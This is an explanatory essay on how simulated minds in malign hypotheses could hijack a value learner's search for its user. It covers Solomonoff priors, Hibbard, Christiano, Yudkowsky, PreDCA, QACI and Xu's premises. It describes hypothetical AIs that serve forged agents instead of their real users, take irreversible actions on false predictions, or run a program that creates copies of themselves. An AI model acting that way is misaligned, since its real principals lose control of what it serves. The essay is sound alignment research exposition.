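# Malign hypotheses and forged agents: how simulated minds could hijack a value learner's search for its humans

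## How a learner with a universal prior looks for its humans

A value learner is a proposed kind of AI system that has to work out what certain people want from what it observes of them, and then act to bring that about, because its designers do not write down its goals. In one common version, the system first builds a model of the world and then searches the model for its user, the human or group of humans whom the designers want it to serve.

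The search can fail simply because the model is poor. AI alignment theorists have also described a stranger failure. Some models that fit the learner's observations may contain simulators, intelligent beings who compute a copy of the learner's situation in order to influence it. A model with such simulators is called a malign hypothesis. A learner that gives it enough weight may mistake the simulators, or something they made, for its user. No experiment has tested this, and the arguments for and against it depend on how an idealised learner weighs its hypotheses.

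### The universal prior

A learner that reasons by probability needs a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any data comes in. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer can run. It goes by the name of the Solomonoff prior or the universal prior. Treat each hypothesis h as a program that generates predictions of the learner's data, and write ℓ(h) for the program's length in bits. Its prior weight is

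w(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h))

so every extra bit halves the weight. The number has a simple origin. If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance that the first ℓ tosses spell out one particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). (The weights sum to no more than one provided that no program is the opening stretch of another, and the definition uses programming languages with that property.)

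The probability of a stretch of data x is then a weighted sum, or mixture, over all the hypotheses:

M(x) = Σₕ w(h) · P(x | h)

Here P(x | h) is the probability of x according to h. For a program with no randomness in it, that is either 1 or 0, and the sum shrinks to the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the prior in this second form and notes that a mixture over probabilistic hypotheses is equivalent. Once the data is in, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis its posterior weight:

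w(h | x) = w(h) · P(x | h) / M(x)

In a comparison of two hypotheses M(x) cancels, and what remains is

w(h₁ | x) / w(h₂ | x) = 2^(ℓ(h₂) − ℓ(h₁)) · P(x | h₁) / P(x | h₂)

This ratio depends only on the programs' length and fit. Anything else a program computes while making its predictions, including minds, affects the ratio only through the bits needed to write it down.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a small example in which the data so far is ten zeros in a row. A Python program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, and one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes several more. Both programs fit the data exactly, so the first gets more weight only because it is shorter.

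The universal prior has two well-known defects. First, it is uncomputable. Evaluating M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far eventually will. An actual machine could only approximate the prior. Second, the prior depends on the choice of programming language, because program length does. Neth points out that in a language with suitably odd basic operations, "ten zeros and then ones" is the shorter program. This dependence is limited, because an interpreter for one language, written in another, has some fixed length of c bits. Switching languages therefore adds at most c bits to the shortest program for any hypothesis and changes its weight by a factor of at most 2^c, though c can be large.

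Defenders of the prior reply that it has computable approximations, and that priors built on different languages converge in their predictions as data accumulates. Neth objects that the computable approximations do not always converge, so the defenders cannot rely on both replies together. A learner looking for people faces a further problem, because the convergence result covers only predictions of data. If two hypotheses predict the same data forever but contain different people, the result does not determine the odds between them.

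### Bridge rules

For a robot with a camera, the data x is a stream of pixel values. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) explains that a program that predicts this stream needs more than physics. The laws of physics describe fields and particles everywhere and don't single out an observer. The program also needs a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies which events in the described world are the learner's own observations. The robot's bridge rule has to pick out one camera on one planet and turn the physical state of its sensor into numbers, in the right order and at the right moments. It also has to connect the learner's output signals to the motors in the robot's arm. A learner is called Cartesian if its hypotheses predict its own stream of observations, so that each hypothesis needs a bridge rule. The name refers to Descartes, who divided the mind from the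 physical world much as this design divides the agent from its environment.

Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics, though few compared with a full description of the state of the universe. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy called the translation from quantum fields to camera pixels "something monstrous". A bridge rule that reads observations off a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as one that reads them off the robot's computer, so before any data arrives a Cartesian learner treats the two locations as about equally plausible.

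Kosoy gave Filan an example of how this affects a learner's reasoning. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. "All black" is a very short description in terms of pixels, but the same event in terms of physics, "this particular sensor receives no light", is complicated, and it would be absurd for the laws of nature to depend on it. The hypothesis "ordinary physics until all the pixels go black, and after that a constant of nature changes" therefore takes only slightly longer to describe in pixels than ordinary physics does, and it fits the data equally well until the towel lands. A physicist would reject it at once, but the Cartesian learner gives it significant weight, because the learner can briefly describe a world that departs from ours at a moment defined by its own observations.

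### From world model to user

The two-stage value learner adds a search for the user to this machinery. After observing x, an idealised version works as follows.

1. It infers hypotheses, by computing w(h | x) for every program h.
2. In each hypothesis it applies an identification rule, the test by which it decides which thing in that hypothesis is the human to serve.
3. It infers a utility function Uₕ from the agent it found in h. The function scores outcomes between 0 and 1 according to what that agent appears to want.
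4. It chooses the action a with the best posterior-weighted utility, which is the action that maximises Σₕ w(h | x) · E[Uₕ | h, a], where E is the expected score if h is true and the learner does a.

The learner builds its world model in stage one, which is step 1 in the list, and the other steps make up stage two. It applies the identification rule and infers utilities inside each hypothesis separately, and never observes its user directly to check the result. It has only a stream of pixels and, for each program, some agent within the program that passes the test. Two programs can predict exactly the same pixels and still yield different agents with different wishes. Having the designers announce who they are on camera would not settle the matter, because the announcement is only more data, and both programs may predict it.

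The identification rule also has to connect physical states to people. Kosoy and Appel observe that any mapping from physical states to the terms in which an agent's values are defined is essentially another bridge rule, with the same problems. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, described a simpler version of this difficulty in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where designers define the utility function through specifications that have to match structures in the learned model. Hibbard noted that the specifications may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. With a malign hypothesis, the specification does find a match, but it is not the user.

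### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Learning human values requires a powerful AI, but building a safe powerful AI requires knowledge of human values. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) addresses this circularity with an early two-stage design. The first-stage agent only learns. It watches for as long as the designers choose while human-level surrogate AIs, independent of it, talk with people and act in the world. It then reports a model of the environment.

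A second agent then takes over and acts. Its designers give it an explicit list of the humans alive at that time. For each person on the list, the agent shows its model of that person an interactive picture of a possible future and collects a score between 0 and 1. It then averages the scores, after a transformation that rewards raising a low score more than raising a high one. The modelled people judge the future as they were when the agent last learned its model, not as they would be in that future, so a plan scores no better for changing people to make them easier to please. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, kept this feature and described it as evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard has the agent periodically relearn its model and redefine its utility function to account for new births and changes in people's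 values, but he concedes that letting the utility function evolve could bring risks too.

On one point the design departs from the idealised algorithm. Hibbard does not keep the mixture. The first-stage agent reports only the single most probable program, the q that maximises

P(x | q) · 4^(−ℓ(q))

Hibbard weights a program of n bits by 4^(−n) instead of 2^(−n) only to keep the sum of the weights finite. In his setup, one program may be the beginning of another, so all 2^n strings of n bits count as programs. With weights of 2^(−n), the programs of each length would contribute a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths would grow without limit.

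Keeping only one program makes the calculation finite. Hibbard admits only programs with limited memory, for which it is possible to decide whether they halt. One such program lists the recorded data in a table. It fits the data perfectly, so any longer program must score lower, and the agent need search only the finite number of programs up to that length. In Marcus Hutter's theory of universal AI, by contrast, the agent sums over every program consistent with its history, weighting each program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ). Hibbard (2019) made the same distinction between a distribution of programs and a single one in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, a later note comparing his design with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

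This difference can help or hurt a malign hypothesis. The intended hypothesis describes the learner's real surroundings, including the real humans. If a malign program is one bit shorter than the intended hypothesis and fits the data equally well, Hibbard's second-stage agent takes all its humans from the malign program. If the malign program ranks second, it has no effect. In the full mixture, both hypotheses contribute in proportion to their weights.

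Hibbard proves that the first-stage agent takes no unintended actions, because it only reports, and its report cannot change a history that is already complete. The proof does not establish which program will rank highest. He says he has no proof for the second stage, but argues that every sane human assigns extinction a very low utility, so the averaged utility must be very low too. This is a fair argument if the modelled humans are the real ones, but the list of names does not guarantee that they are. The second-stage agent can reach the people in the model through the same speech and vision channels that the surrogates used, so in effect it serves whatever in the model responds through those channels.

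### A toy pair: 300 bits and 290

Some invented numbers make the weighing concrete. Suppose the intended hypothesis costs 300 bits and a malign one costs 290, perhaps because its simulators have put the learner's observations where a shorter bridge rule can reach them. Suppose also that both fit all the data equally. The fit cancels, and the posterior odds are

w(malign | x) / w(intended | x) = 2^(−290) / 2^(−300) = 2^10 = 1,024

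or 1,024 to 1 for the malign hypothesis. If no other hypothesis survives the data, the malign one holds 99.9 per cent of the posterior. The totals themselves do not matter: at 3,000,300 bits against 3,000,290 the odds would be the same. Kosoy's own illustration to Filan was a saving of a hundred bits, which gives a factor of 2^100, about a one followed by thirty zeros.

A different choice of programming language could close or reverse the ten-bit gap, because an interpreter from one language to another usually takes more than ten bits. The number of hypotheses also matters, because their weights add. Together, 1,024 separate malign hypotheses of 300 bits each would weigh as much as the single 290-bit hypothesis, and any further programs that describe the real surroundings would likewise add weight to the other side.

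The learner uses these odds to choose between actions. In the malign hypothesis, a forged agent, meaning one that is not the user, passes the identification rule. Suppose one available action would raise the real user's utility from 0 to 1 and do nothing for the forged agent, while a second would raise the forged agent's utility by 0.01 and do nothing for the user. Weighted by the posterior, the first action is worth 1/1,025, or about 0.001, and the second is worth 0.01 × 1,024/1,025, or about 0.01, so the learner picks the second. With these weights, it would do so for any gain to the forged agent above 1/1,024 of the utility scale.

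## What a forged agent is, and how each way of identifying humans can be deceived

In the toy pair of hypotheses, the learner neglected its real user because a forged agent passed the identification rule in the heavier hypothesis. To define a forged agent exactly, write R(h) for the agent that the identification rule picks out in hypothesis h. An agent g in h is forged if four conditions hold:

1. h fits the learner's data.
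2. R(h) = g, so the learner takes g's wishes for the wishes of its user.
3. g is neither the user nor a faithful copy of the user.
4. Simulators in h arranged for g to pass the rule, in order to influence the learner.

Condition 3 mentions copies because simulators may compute the learner's whole surroundings, people included. If the rule picks an unaltered copy of the user, the learner infers the same utility function it would have inferred from the original, and the simulators gain nothing. If they have edited the copy's wishes, the copy counts as forged. A forged agent may also be one of the simulators, or a program they wrote. It only has to resemble a person in the respects the rule tests.

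The forged agent exists only inside a hypothesis. Theorists call this an acausal attack, in which the attacker never touches the learner or sends it a signal, and gains influence only because the learner reasons that the attacker may be simulating it.

### Failures that resemble forgery

Without condition 4, the definition would also cover accidental errors. For example, a rule meant to find the person who types at a certain terminal might, in the intended hypothesis, find the cleaner who wipes the keyboard every night. The learner would then serve the wrong person, though nobody planned it. Such accidents will tend to favour different things in different hypotheses, so they partly cancel when the learner averages over hypotheses. Simulators with a common aim all favour the same thing, so their influence doesn't cancel in this way. They can also study the identification rule, since the learner's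 code is part of what they simulate, and adapt to any change the designers make to it.

Reward tampering is a different failure. Some AI systems maximise a reward signal, a number that arrives through a physical channel, and a capable system might take control of that channel. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Tamsin Leake describes a simple version, in which an AI whose goal is that its predicted stimuli look like a nice world would interfere with its own inputs. A two-stage value learner gains nothing by faking its inputs, because it scores the contents of its hypotheses, but a forged agent can mislead it even when every sensor works correctly.

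A learner might also manipulate real people, for instance by persuading its user to want something easier to provide. Manipulation changes the user, which an onlooker could in principle notice, whereas a learner deceived by a forged agent leaves the user unchanged and works for someone else. Hibbard's safeguard, in which people judge the future from their earlier perspective, removes one motive for manipulation but doesn't protect against a forged agent, whose wishes are wrong from the start.

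### Prediction hijack and identification hijack

In a prediction hijack, a malign hypothesis steers the learner by matching the data until a moment the simulators choose, then making a false prediction. The learner might expect, for example, that everyone in the building will die at midnight unless it hands control of a factory to a certain program. The simulators get what they want if the learner acts on the prediction before it proves false.

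In an identification hijack, the malign hypothesis can always make the same predictions about the learner's observations as the intended hypothesis, and differ only in which agent satisfies the identification rule.

In the toy pair, the malign hypothesis began 1,024 to 1 ahead. If it is deterministic and makes one false prediction, P(x | h) falls to zero, and so do its odds. If it predicts exactly what the intended hypothesis predicts, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 after a century of observation. A prediction hijack can therefore last only until observation contradicts it, although one irreversible action before then may be enough.

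Vanessa Kosoy has a story with alternative endings. A being wakes in a chalk circle with no memories, though it has a language and can reason. Seven people in odd robes stand around it, and their leader tearfully hails it as the Holy One. He is El'Azar, one of the Seven Great Wizards of the realm of Bayaria, who have worked for thirty years on the spell that summoned it. Forty years ago, a powerful but unwise wizard tried to multiply her power with a spell that destroyed her and left a weak spot in the fabric of the cosmos. Creatures from the Abyss have gnawed at the spot ever since, and they will soon break through and consume everything. The wizards cannot solve the problem in time, but they have calculated that the Holy One can.

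The Holy One has a great desire to help whoever summoned her, which the wizards built into the spell. She soon understands this universe far better than Bayaria's scholars do, and the repair looks easy. But it bothers her that she doesn't know why she is the Holy One and not El'Azar, a creature of the Abyss, a milkmaid in the village of Elmland, or some clump of water in the Western Sea. Through an oversight, the spell made her a Cartesian learner, so she wants a theory that explains her own observations, and what she observes depends on who she is.

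To answer the question, the Holy One invents "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilisations want. She cannot predict any one such universe in detail, but she can estimate statistics over all of them. She finds that many simple universes contain civilisations inclined to simulate a world like Bayaria. They would focus on her point of view and write it into the simplest microscopic features of their universe that they can control, to make her conclude that she is in such a simulation. This idea explains very well why she is the Holy One, though it does little to explain the laws of Bayaria, which are simple anyway.

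In the main ending, the Holy One decides that the simulators are the ones who truly summoned her, estimates what they want, and sets about providing it. This is an identification hijack, because it changes only her answer to "who summoned me?" Bayaria looks just as it would if El'Azar had told her the whole truth, so nothing she will ever see has to contradict her belief. Kosoy's alternative ending describes a prediction hijack, in which the Holy One instead estimates how the simulators will later change the simulation so that it departs from the laws she has worked out. If Bayaria is real, that change never comes, and anything she did in expectation of it was a mistake.

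The main ending depends on how the wizards phrased the desire. A reader of the story objected that a human in the Holy One's place would more likely become attached to El'Azar, who is standing right there, than to the abstract idea of "my summoner". A spell that pointed at El'Azar himself would block the main ending. Kosoy's reply amounts to a different hijack, in which the agent still tries to help the right people but the malign hypothesis misleads it about what will happen to them. Someone convinced that simulators will send a family to heaven if he stabs the family, and to hell if he does not, might stab them for their own good.

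### Rule (a): the simplest program that reproduces a person

One way to identify a person to a machine is to record a lot of what the person says and does, then define the person as the shortest program that reproduces the record. The length of that program is the record's Kolmogorov complexity. Paul Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) lists several ways that formal specifications of humans can fail when they rely on such measures.

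One of these hazards can arise without an attacker. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour consists essentially of that description, and the designers have learned nothing about the person in particular. Forgery becomes possible when an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person. Such an agent may be able to determine what the person will say by simulating the experiment in which the designers collect their record. If it can also alter the person's environment, it can control the results without the person realising. Christiano thought that changing the complexity measure or using a more specific model of computation might deal with one or another of these hazards, but that the problems did not look easy to solve in general.

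Suppose the record holds 10,000 answers that someone gave to written questions, and the designers want to know what she would say to question 10,001. A program that runs a universe, finds a simulation of her inside it and reads off the simulation's replies will match all 10,000 answers if the simulators don't interfere during those questions. They can then choose the program's next output. Asking the real woman question 10,001 may expose the fraud, but the designers may want answers to questions that nobody can ever ask her.

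The next year, Christiano (2012) made a proposal of that kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. It made precise a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that designers might specify a procedure for arriving at values instead of the values themselves. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal in two steps: make a mathematical model of one human brain, then specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the brain settles on. The essay compares this result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to work out. Nobody can compute the result exactly, but the hope is that a capable AI could approximate it.

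Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. If the designers obtain the brain model by looking for the simplest program that fits a record, the hazards of 2011 also apply to the first step. Nobody can check the second step by observation, because the centuries of reflection never take place. Simulators who supply the brain can therefore make its deliberations end in a conclusion they choose and still predict every observation the AI makes.

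### Rule (b): whatever causes the keystrokes

A natural way to define an AI's programmers is as whatever causes the keystrokes it receives at its terminal. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a "do what I mean" design, in which the AI finds the programmers in its environment, models them, and cares about what they really wanted it to do. The example is in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (last edited in 2016), a page he wrote for Arbital, a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment.

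To forge an agent, a distant superintelligence runs many simulations of AIs that our AI cannot tell apart from itself. If there are a million simulated AIs and one real one, and our AI considers itself equally likely to be any of them, it concludes that it is almost certainly simulated. In a simulation, the superintelligence chooses what causes the keystrokes. Yudkowsky compares this to "a remote root attack", a break-in over a network that gives an intruder full control of a computer.

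His argument does not depend on the universal prior. He expects the attack to succeed by default under three conditions. First, the AI must treat itself as a physical system inside the world it is studying when it reasons about the causes of its sensations, or do something similar. Second, it must think that distant superintelligences are likely to care about what happens in our part of the universe, and that they use a logical decision theory, under which an agent considers how its choice correlates with other agents' predictions of that choice. Third, the AI's beliefs about the environment must be able to change what it is trying to do. The "cause of the keystrokes" rule meets this third condition by construction.

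The decision theory matters because the AI and the superintelligence don't communicate. The immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. A superintelligence that reasons this way treats its policy as if the policy controlled the AI's predictions about it. The AI therefore predicts that the superintelligence will run the simulations, and revises its view of its own situation. This is worthwhile for the superintelligence because it uses little computation and may gain the whole region of space and time that our AI could influence. Yudkowsky adds that the superintelligence would prefer to be believed without running the simulations.

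Yudkowsky credits Christiano with noticing the problem as a security issue, and Rolf Nelson with a less general precedent. According to a commenter on Arbital's copy of the page, Nelson imagined a friendly AI as the simulator and an unfriendly one as the target. Commenters there also disagree about whether an AI that believes it is in a simulation has made an error, and about how confident it should be. Yudkowsky concludes that designers should think twice about any architecture in which a belief about the environment is enough to cause a catastrophe. He would prefer a check that depends on direct sensation, such as a switch the programmers can physically press, because a distant superintelligence cannot control what the AI believes about the switch. He also thinks that most AIs should, if possible, not think about distant superintelligences.

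"Whatever causes" is a loose test even without an attacker. A keystroke is caused by a finger, but also by a programmer, and perhaps by the programmer's manager. If the simulators include faithful copies of the programmers, the causal chain continues past the copies to the people running the simulation. The rule would need a principled place to stop along that chain, which the word "cause" does not provide.

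### Rule (c): whoever could have stopped the AI from existing

Kosoy's PreDCA protocol looks for precursors, agents that could have prevented the learner from coming into existence. The people who build and launch an AI qualify because they could have left it switched off. In a malign hypothesis, the simulators also qualify without having to disguise themselves, since the learner exists only because they chose to run it.

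The rule can also select the wrong thing without any deception. Leake, whose own plan started from PreDCA, worried that it might select a nearby fly or the process of evolution. PreDCA therefore adds a classification step after detection. In Leake's description, this step applies further criteria to make sure that the precursor is the intended human, and the AI extrapolates the precursor's utility function only afterward. Leake found that some of the mathematics was explained, while other parts seemed to be expected to work on their own.

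### Rule (d): the location of a particular file

Leake's alternative, called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), searches for a long string of bits instead of an agent. She chose a string of bits because it is less abstract than an agent and mathematics can give firmer guarantees about it.

1. Before the AI exists, a computer generates a very large random file, several gigabytes long. This is the question.
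2. A person reads the file and has about a week to produce an answer, which goes into another file. The real question is only noise, so the real answer hardly matters.
3. The designers then launch the AI. Its goal is a mathematical expression that refers to the answer the person would have given if the file had held a real question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.
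4. The AI outputs one action, the best one it can find by that score, and stops.

To define "the answer the person would have given", the formula has to locate the file among all computable universes. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, do this with pairs of programs. One program splits the state of a world into the file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with a different file. Pairs get more weight if they are simple and run quickly, and if the altered worlds share their past with the original. No part of the formula refers to a human, so the learner's user is whoever happens to answer the file.

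The random file is several gigabytes long, so the same pattern is very unlikely to turn up elsewhere by chance. Leake still expects some "naive" mislocations, where the formula picks out the wrong thing at random, and hopes that the correct locations will outweigh them in the average. She considers "adversarial" mislocations harder to deal with. An AI launched shortly after the question appears could fill its future with fake answer files in the right format, and the formula might find those instead of the person's.

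Leake and Persson use three main measures against forgery. First, answers must carry a signature, a long string computed from a seed by a function that people can run beforehand but that takes too much computation for the AI to evaluate. Second, the formula takes only the matches closest in time, so that it picks the person's answer over anything a later AI produces. Third, the AI receives large bodies of data, such as a copy of Wikipedia and its own code, to help identify which world it is in. The signature makes forgery hard for the AI and for programs inside the search. But simulators with ample computers could presumably evaluate the function, and a simulation of our world detailed enough to include the person would also include her signed answer.

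Leake leaves open, for someone who knows more physics, whether alien superintelligences could forge any file at all if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. On that interpretation, every outcome of a random process occurs in some branch of the universe. The worry has some force because the genuine file is random too. If it has n bits that come from a quantum source, it appears in about 2^(−n) of the branches descending from the moment of its creation. An alien that generates a random file of the same length produces the same string in the same fraction of its own branches, and an alien that generates many files produces it in a larger fraction. A longer file therefore makes accidental matches rarer without favouring the original over a determined forger.

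Her remaining hopes are that the person inside the interval works out a decision theory that lets the plan ignore such attackers, and that a bargaining rule reduces the influence of threats. Leake and Persson also considered having the person supply a utility function over worlds instead of scores for actions. An AI with such a goal might give less weight to worlds where it is in a hijacked simulation, because it can steer little of the future there. They found it unclear how to arrange this, or whether it would help much.

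### Replacing the human, adding a rival, altering the human

The simulators can replace the human, add a rival candidate alongside the human, or keep the human but change what the learner can infer from them. These three kinds of forgery call for different checks.

Christiano describes a case of replacement in Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*. An AI called A does its tasks by predicting what its user would do, except for a random 1 per cent of tasks, which a human does. A then reads a message urging it to run a program P. P would create N copies of A in its exact current state, but whenever a copy consulted its human, a program X would respond instead. X always responds to the message by running P. The message also says that a similar attack may already have compromised the computer.

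A real human would throw the message away. In a simulated copy, the "human" would run P. So A's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to be a copy. Let ε be the probability that an attack is already under way, and p the probability that A runs P. The probability that the copies exist at all is then

q = ε + p − εp

The expected number of simulated copies is qN, against one real A. If A counts each of them equally, it takes itself to be simulated with probability qN/(qN + 1). Since A imitates its human, it runs P with that same probability:

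p = qN/(qN + 1)

With ε = 0, A can consistently refuse, because p = 0 makes q = 0 and the equation holds. A tiny ε removes that solution. If ε is one in a million and N is a billion, q is at least one in a million, so qN is at least 1,000 and p must be above 0.999. Putting that p back into the formula brings q close to 1 and p even closer. A therefore almost certainly runs P, which creates the copies it was worried about.

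This is replacement combined with a prediction hijack, because A is wrong about what its real human would do, and the random 1 per cent of consultations can reveal the error. Christiano thought the problem was probably not a deal-breaker, because he expected it to affect even fairly weak reasoners, so people would see evidence of such failures long before they became catastrophic. He also considered giving A an explicit program that computes the operator's judgement, such as a brain emulation, so that nobody could swap the human for something else. Forgery would still be possible, but in a different form. If the emulation takes too much computation to run often, A has to rely on beliefs about what it would output, and unless A understands the code well enough, A cannot rule out that a simulator has tampered with it.

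The other two kinds leave a human in the hypothesis. Such rivals include simulators who stand behind faithful copies of the programmers, simulators who count as precursors alongside the people who built the AI, and an alien with its own copy of the QACI file. The damage a rival does depends on how the rule handles multiple candidates. If the rule picks only the best match, it chooses a rival over the real user even when the rival's score is only slightly better. If it divides its weight equally among all who pass, 99 rivals leave the real user with 1 per cent. A rule that rejects any hypothesis with more than one candidate would prevent both outcomes, but it would also reject the intended hypothesis whenever two real people built the machine together.

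Altering the human is harder to check for. In Christiano's 2011 case, the simulators keep the person but control what happens around them, so that the simulation fits the record and the person's later answers serve the simulators. They might also edit a memory or preference that has not yet affected anything the learner observed. The simulators could use less computation by simulating the person only in as much detail as the camera records, with no settled wishes behind the visible behaviour. Many utility functions would then fit that behaviour equally well, and the learner would choose between them using its prior assumptions about utility functions, which the simulators can study in its code.

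Such a person sits at the right keyboard, pressed the right switch and wrote the right file, so they pass every rule based on causes or locations. Only their wishes differ from the real user's, and the learner has no independent account of the real user's wishes to compare them with.

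## The argument that simulators gain weight in the universal prior, premise by premise

A forged agent does no harm unless the malign hypothesis containing it has enough weight. In the toy pair, the malign hypothesis had a ten-bit lead by assumption. Paul Christiano's 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, gives a reason to expect such a lead. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) works through his argument with examples, objections and replies. Both pieces discuss prediction hijacks.

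Xu begins with an analogy to a version of Python whose interpreter deletes every letter outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. A program of 100 letters now takes 1,000. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and typing exec takes 40 letters, so the same program can be written in 140. Nearly every short program in the awkward language would therefore use exec to run ordinary Python, and would inherit any security hole in ordinary Python, even one that the awkward language's designers had closed.

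Programs that predict people may work in a similarly indirect way. To predict what a woman will type next, a program could simulate her and her room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and output what the woman types in their simulation. The universal prior ignores running time, so the last program gets no less weight for being extremely slow. If it is also the shortest, the inhabitants of the other universe control part of the prediction. The argument that this happens often enough to matter has five premises.

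### Premise 1: some short programs produce universes with intelligent life

Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a simple rule about neighbours decides which cells are alive at the next step. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have fitted the rule into 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the smallest figure, because simulators can concentrate on learners whose language happens to give the simulators' own universe a short description. He allows 8 bytes (64 bits) for a starting pattern, enough to fill an 8-by-8 square, and 2 bytes for a rule that reads data out of the grid. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

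The starting pattern is the weak item. As evidence, Xu cites a 10-cell pattern that can grow forever and a 12-cell pattern in a related game that can copy itself. Growth and copying fall well short of intelligence. Nobody has shown that any of the 2^64 patterns in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligence, and the Game of Life might need a far larger starting pattern to produce it.

The reply is that the intended hypothesis must also describe a universe that supports life, because the learner's builders are alive. A malign hypothesis could use the same laws of physics. Premise 1 therefore requires only a universe with intelligent life that takes few more bits to describe than ours, which is a much safer claim than that such a universe fits into 16 bytes.

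### Premise 2: some of that life wants influence over other universes

If a learner makes decisions with the universal prior, whoever controls a large part of the prior can control the decisions. Xu imagines a learner that uses the prior to choose which program to write and run next. Simulators could steer it towards a program that serves them, or even one that contains them, and so enter a universe they could never physically reach.

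The argument doesn't require every civilisation to want this. If one in 1,000 does, the malign hypothesis keeps a thousandth of its weight, equivalent to adding about 10 bits to its description. Christiano considers a civilisation with a 1 per cent probability of committing to the project, which adds about 7 bits.

The objection is that, to find its targets, the civilisation might have to simulate enormous numbers of universes on computers that it could use for things it values directly, such as happy copies of its own members. In return, it would get only a small share of influence over strangers' beliefs, because it would have to split that influence with all its rivals. Cole Wyeth, a former sceptic, explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) why he now takes the argument more seriously, but he still suspects that caring so much about distant universes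 is a philosophical mistake.

Xu answers that the effort required is roughly fixed, while the same research serves a great many targets. Christiano adds that the learner is at risk whether few or many civilisations compete. If few compete, each can win a lot of influence, which gives others a reason to join. If so many compete that none wins much, simulators already hold most of the prior's weight. This argument assumes that winning all the influence would be worth more than the effort of competing, since otherwise no civilisation would compete.

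Another objection to Christiano's 7 bits is that giving a project 1 per cent of its concern doesn't mean a civilisation will carry it out 1 per cent of the time. It may always find something better to do. But it could instead give the project a tiny share of its resources every time, and whether that is enough depends on premise 4.

### Premise 3: it can work out where the prior is used for important decisions

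Christiano tells this part as a story about our descendants, who live for an immensely long time and discover that their physics has a very short description in one particular model of computation, say as a Turing machine with 22 states. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on tapes, following a finite table of instructions for each state it can be in.) They have simulated vast numbers of civilisations, and know that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines. They look for learners in those civilisations because such learners give our descendants' universe a short description. They then pick out the learners whose decisions matter and calculate what each one observes.

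The most direct objection is that the universal prior is uncomputable. The simulators live inside a program, so they cannot evaluate the prior or simulate anyone who does. Either their targets live in universes that no program can simulate, because machines there can do uncomputable things, or the targets use a computable substitute, which the simulators could reason about. But a sensible substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe, whose inhabitants simulate further universes, is extremely slow. The simulators could then influence only the exact prior, which they cannot reason about.

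Self-simulation makes the problem worse. If the substitute runs the simulators' own program, they are simulating a universe that contains a simulation of themselves. Each nested copy runs more slowly than the one around it, because most of the machine's computation goes into simulating galaxies the simulators don't need. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the learner reads a bit from the simulators' universe, that moment may be far in the simulators' own past, and they can no longer choose the bit.

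People can influence a procedure without running it. Suppose a government consults ten experts. One of them can guess how ministers will decide whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government. Simulators could likewise infer how the learner will behave later without simulating every step in between. Humans, who as far as anyone knows live in a computable universe, already reason about the exact prior well enough to prove theorems about it. The simulators need a finite collection of facts about a particular learner, chiefly its programming language, its observations and the decision it faces, none of which requires a value for M(x).

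It is unclear whether an approximate understanding is good enough, because in some problems a small error makes the answer qualitatively different. An engineer who ignores the layer of air next to a wing's surface will get the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. Simulators who are slightly wrong about a procedure that contains them could also reach badly wrong conclusions.

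For the idealised learner, though, uncomputability is a problem for every hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy points out in her review of Xu's post that a learner with the exact universal prior cannot exist in any universe it can learn about. Its actions would depend on uncomputable results, so no program, intended or malign, could keep predicting what its camera saw after it acted. The objection therefore gives the intended hypothesis no advantage for this learner. It is much stronger against simulators who target a real machine, especially one that penalises slow programs.

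### Premise 4: it can control a cheaply described output channel

A malign program has to run its universe and then read a stream of data out of it. It reads the data using a bridge rule that can point at any place in that universe, and the place it points at is the output channel. In the Game of Life, the channel might be one cell that the program samples at regular intervals.

The inhabitants want to write on the channels with the shortest descriptions, because those carry the most weight. Xu reasons that a cell that was alive at the very start takes fewer bits to specify than an arbitrary cell, and that reporting its value takes fewer bits than reporting the opposite. He also describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control that output, but the rule is so long that we would gain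 almost no influence by doing so. A civilisation can use many channels at once, but because weight halves with every extra bit, a few small regions of space may give it most of the available influence.

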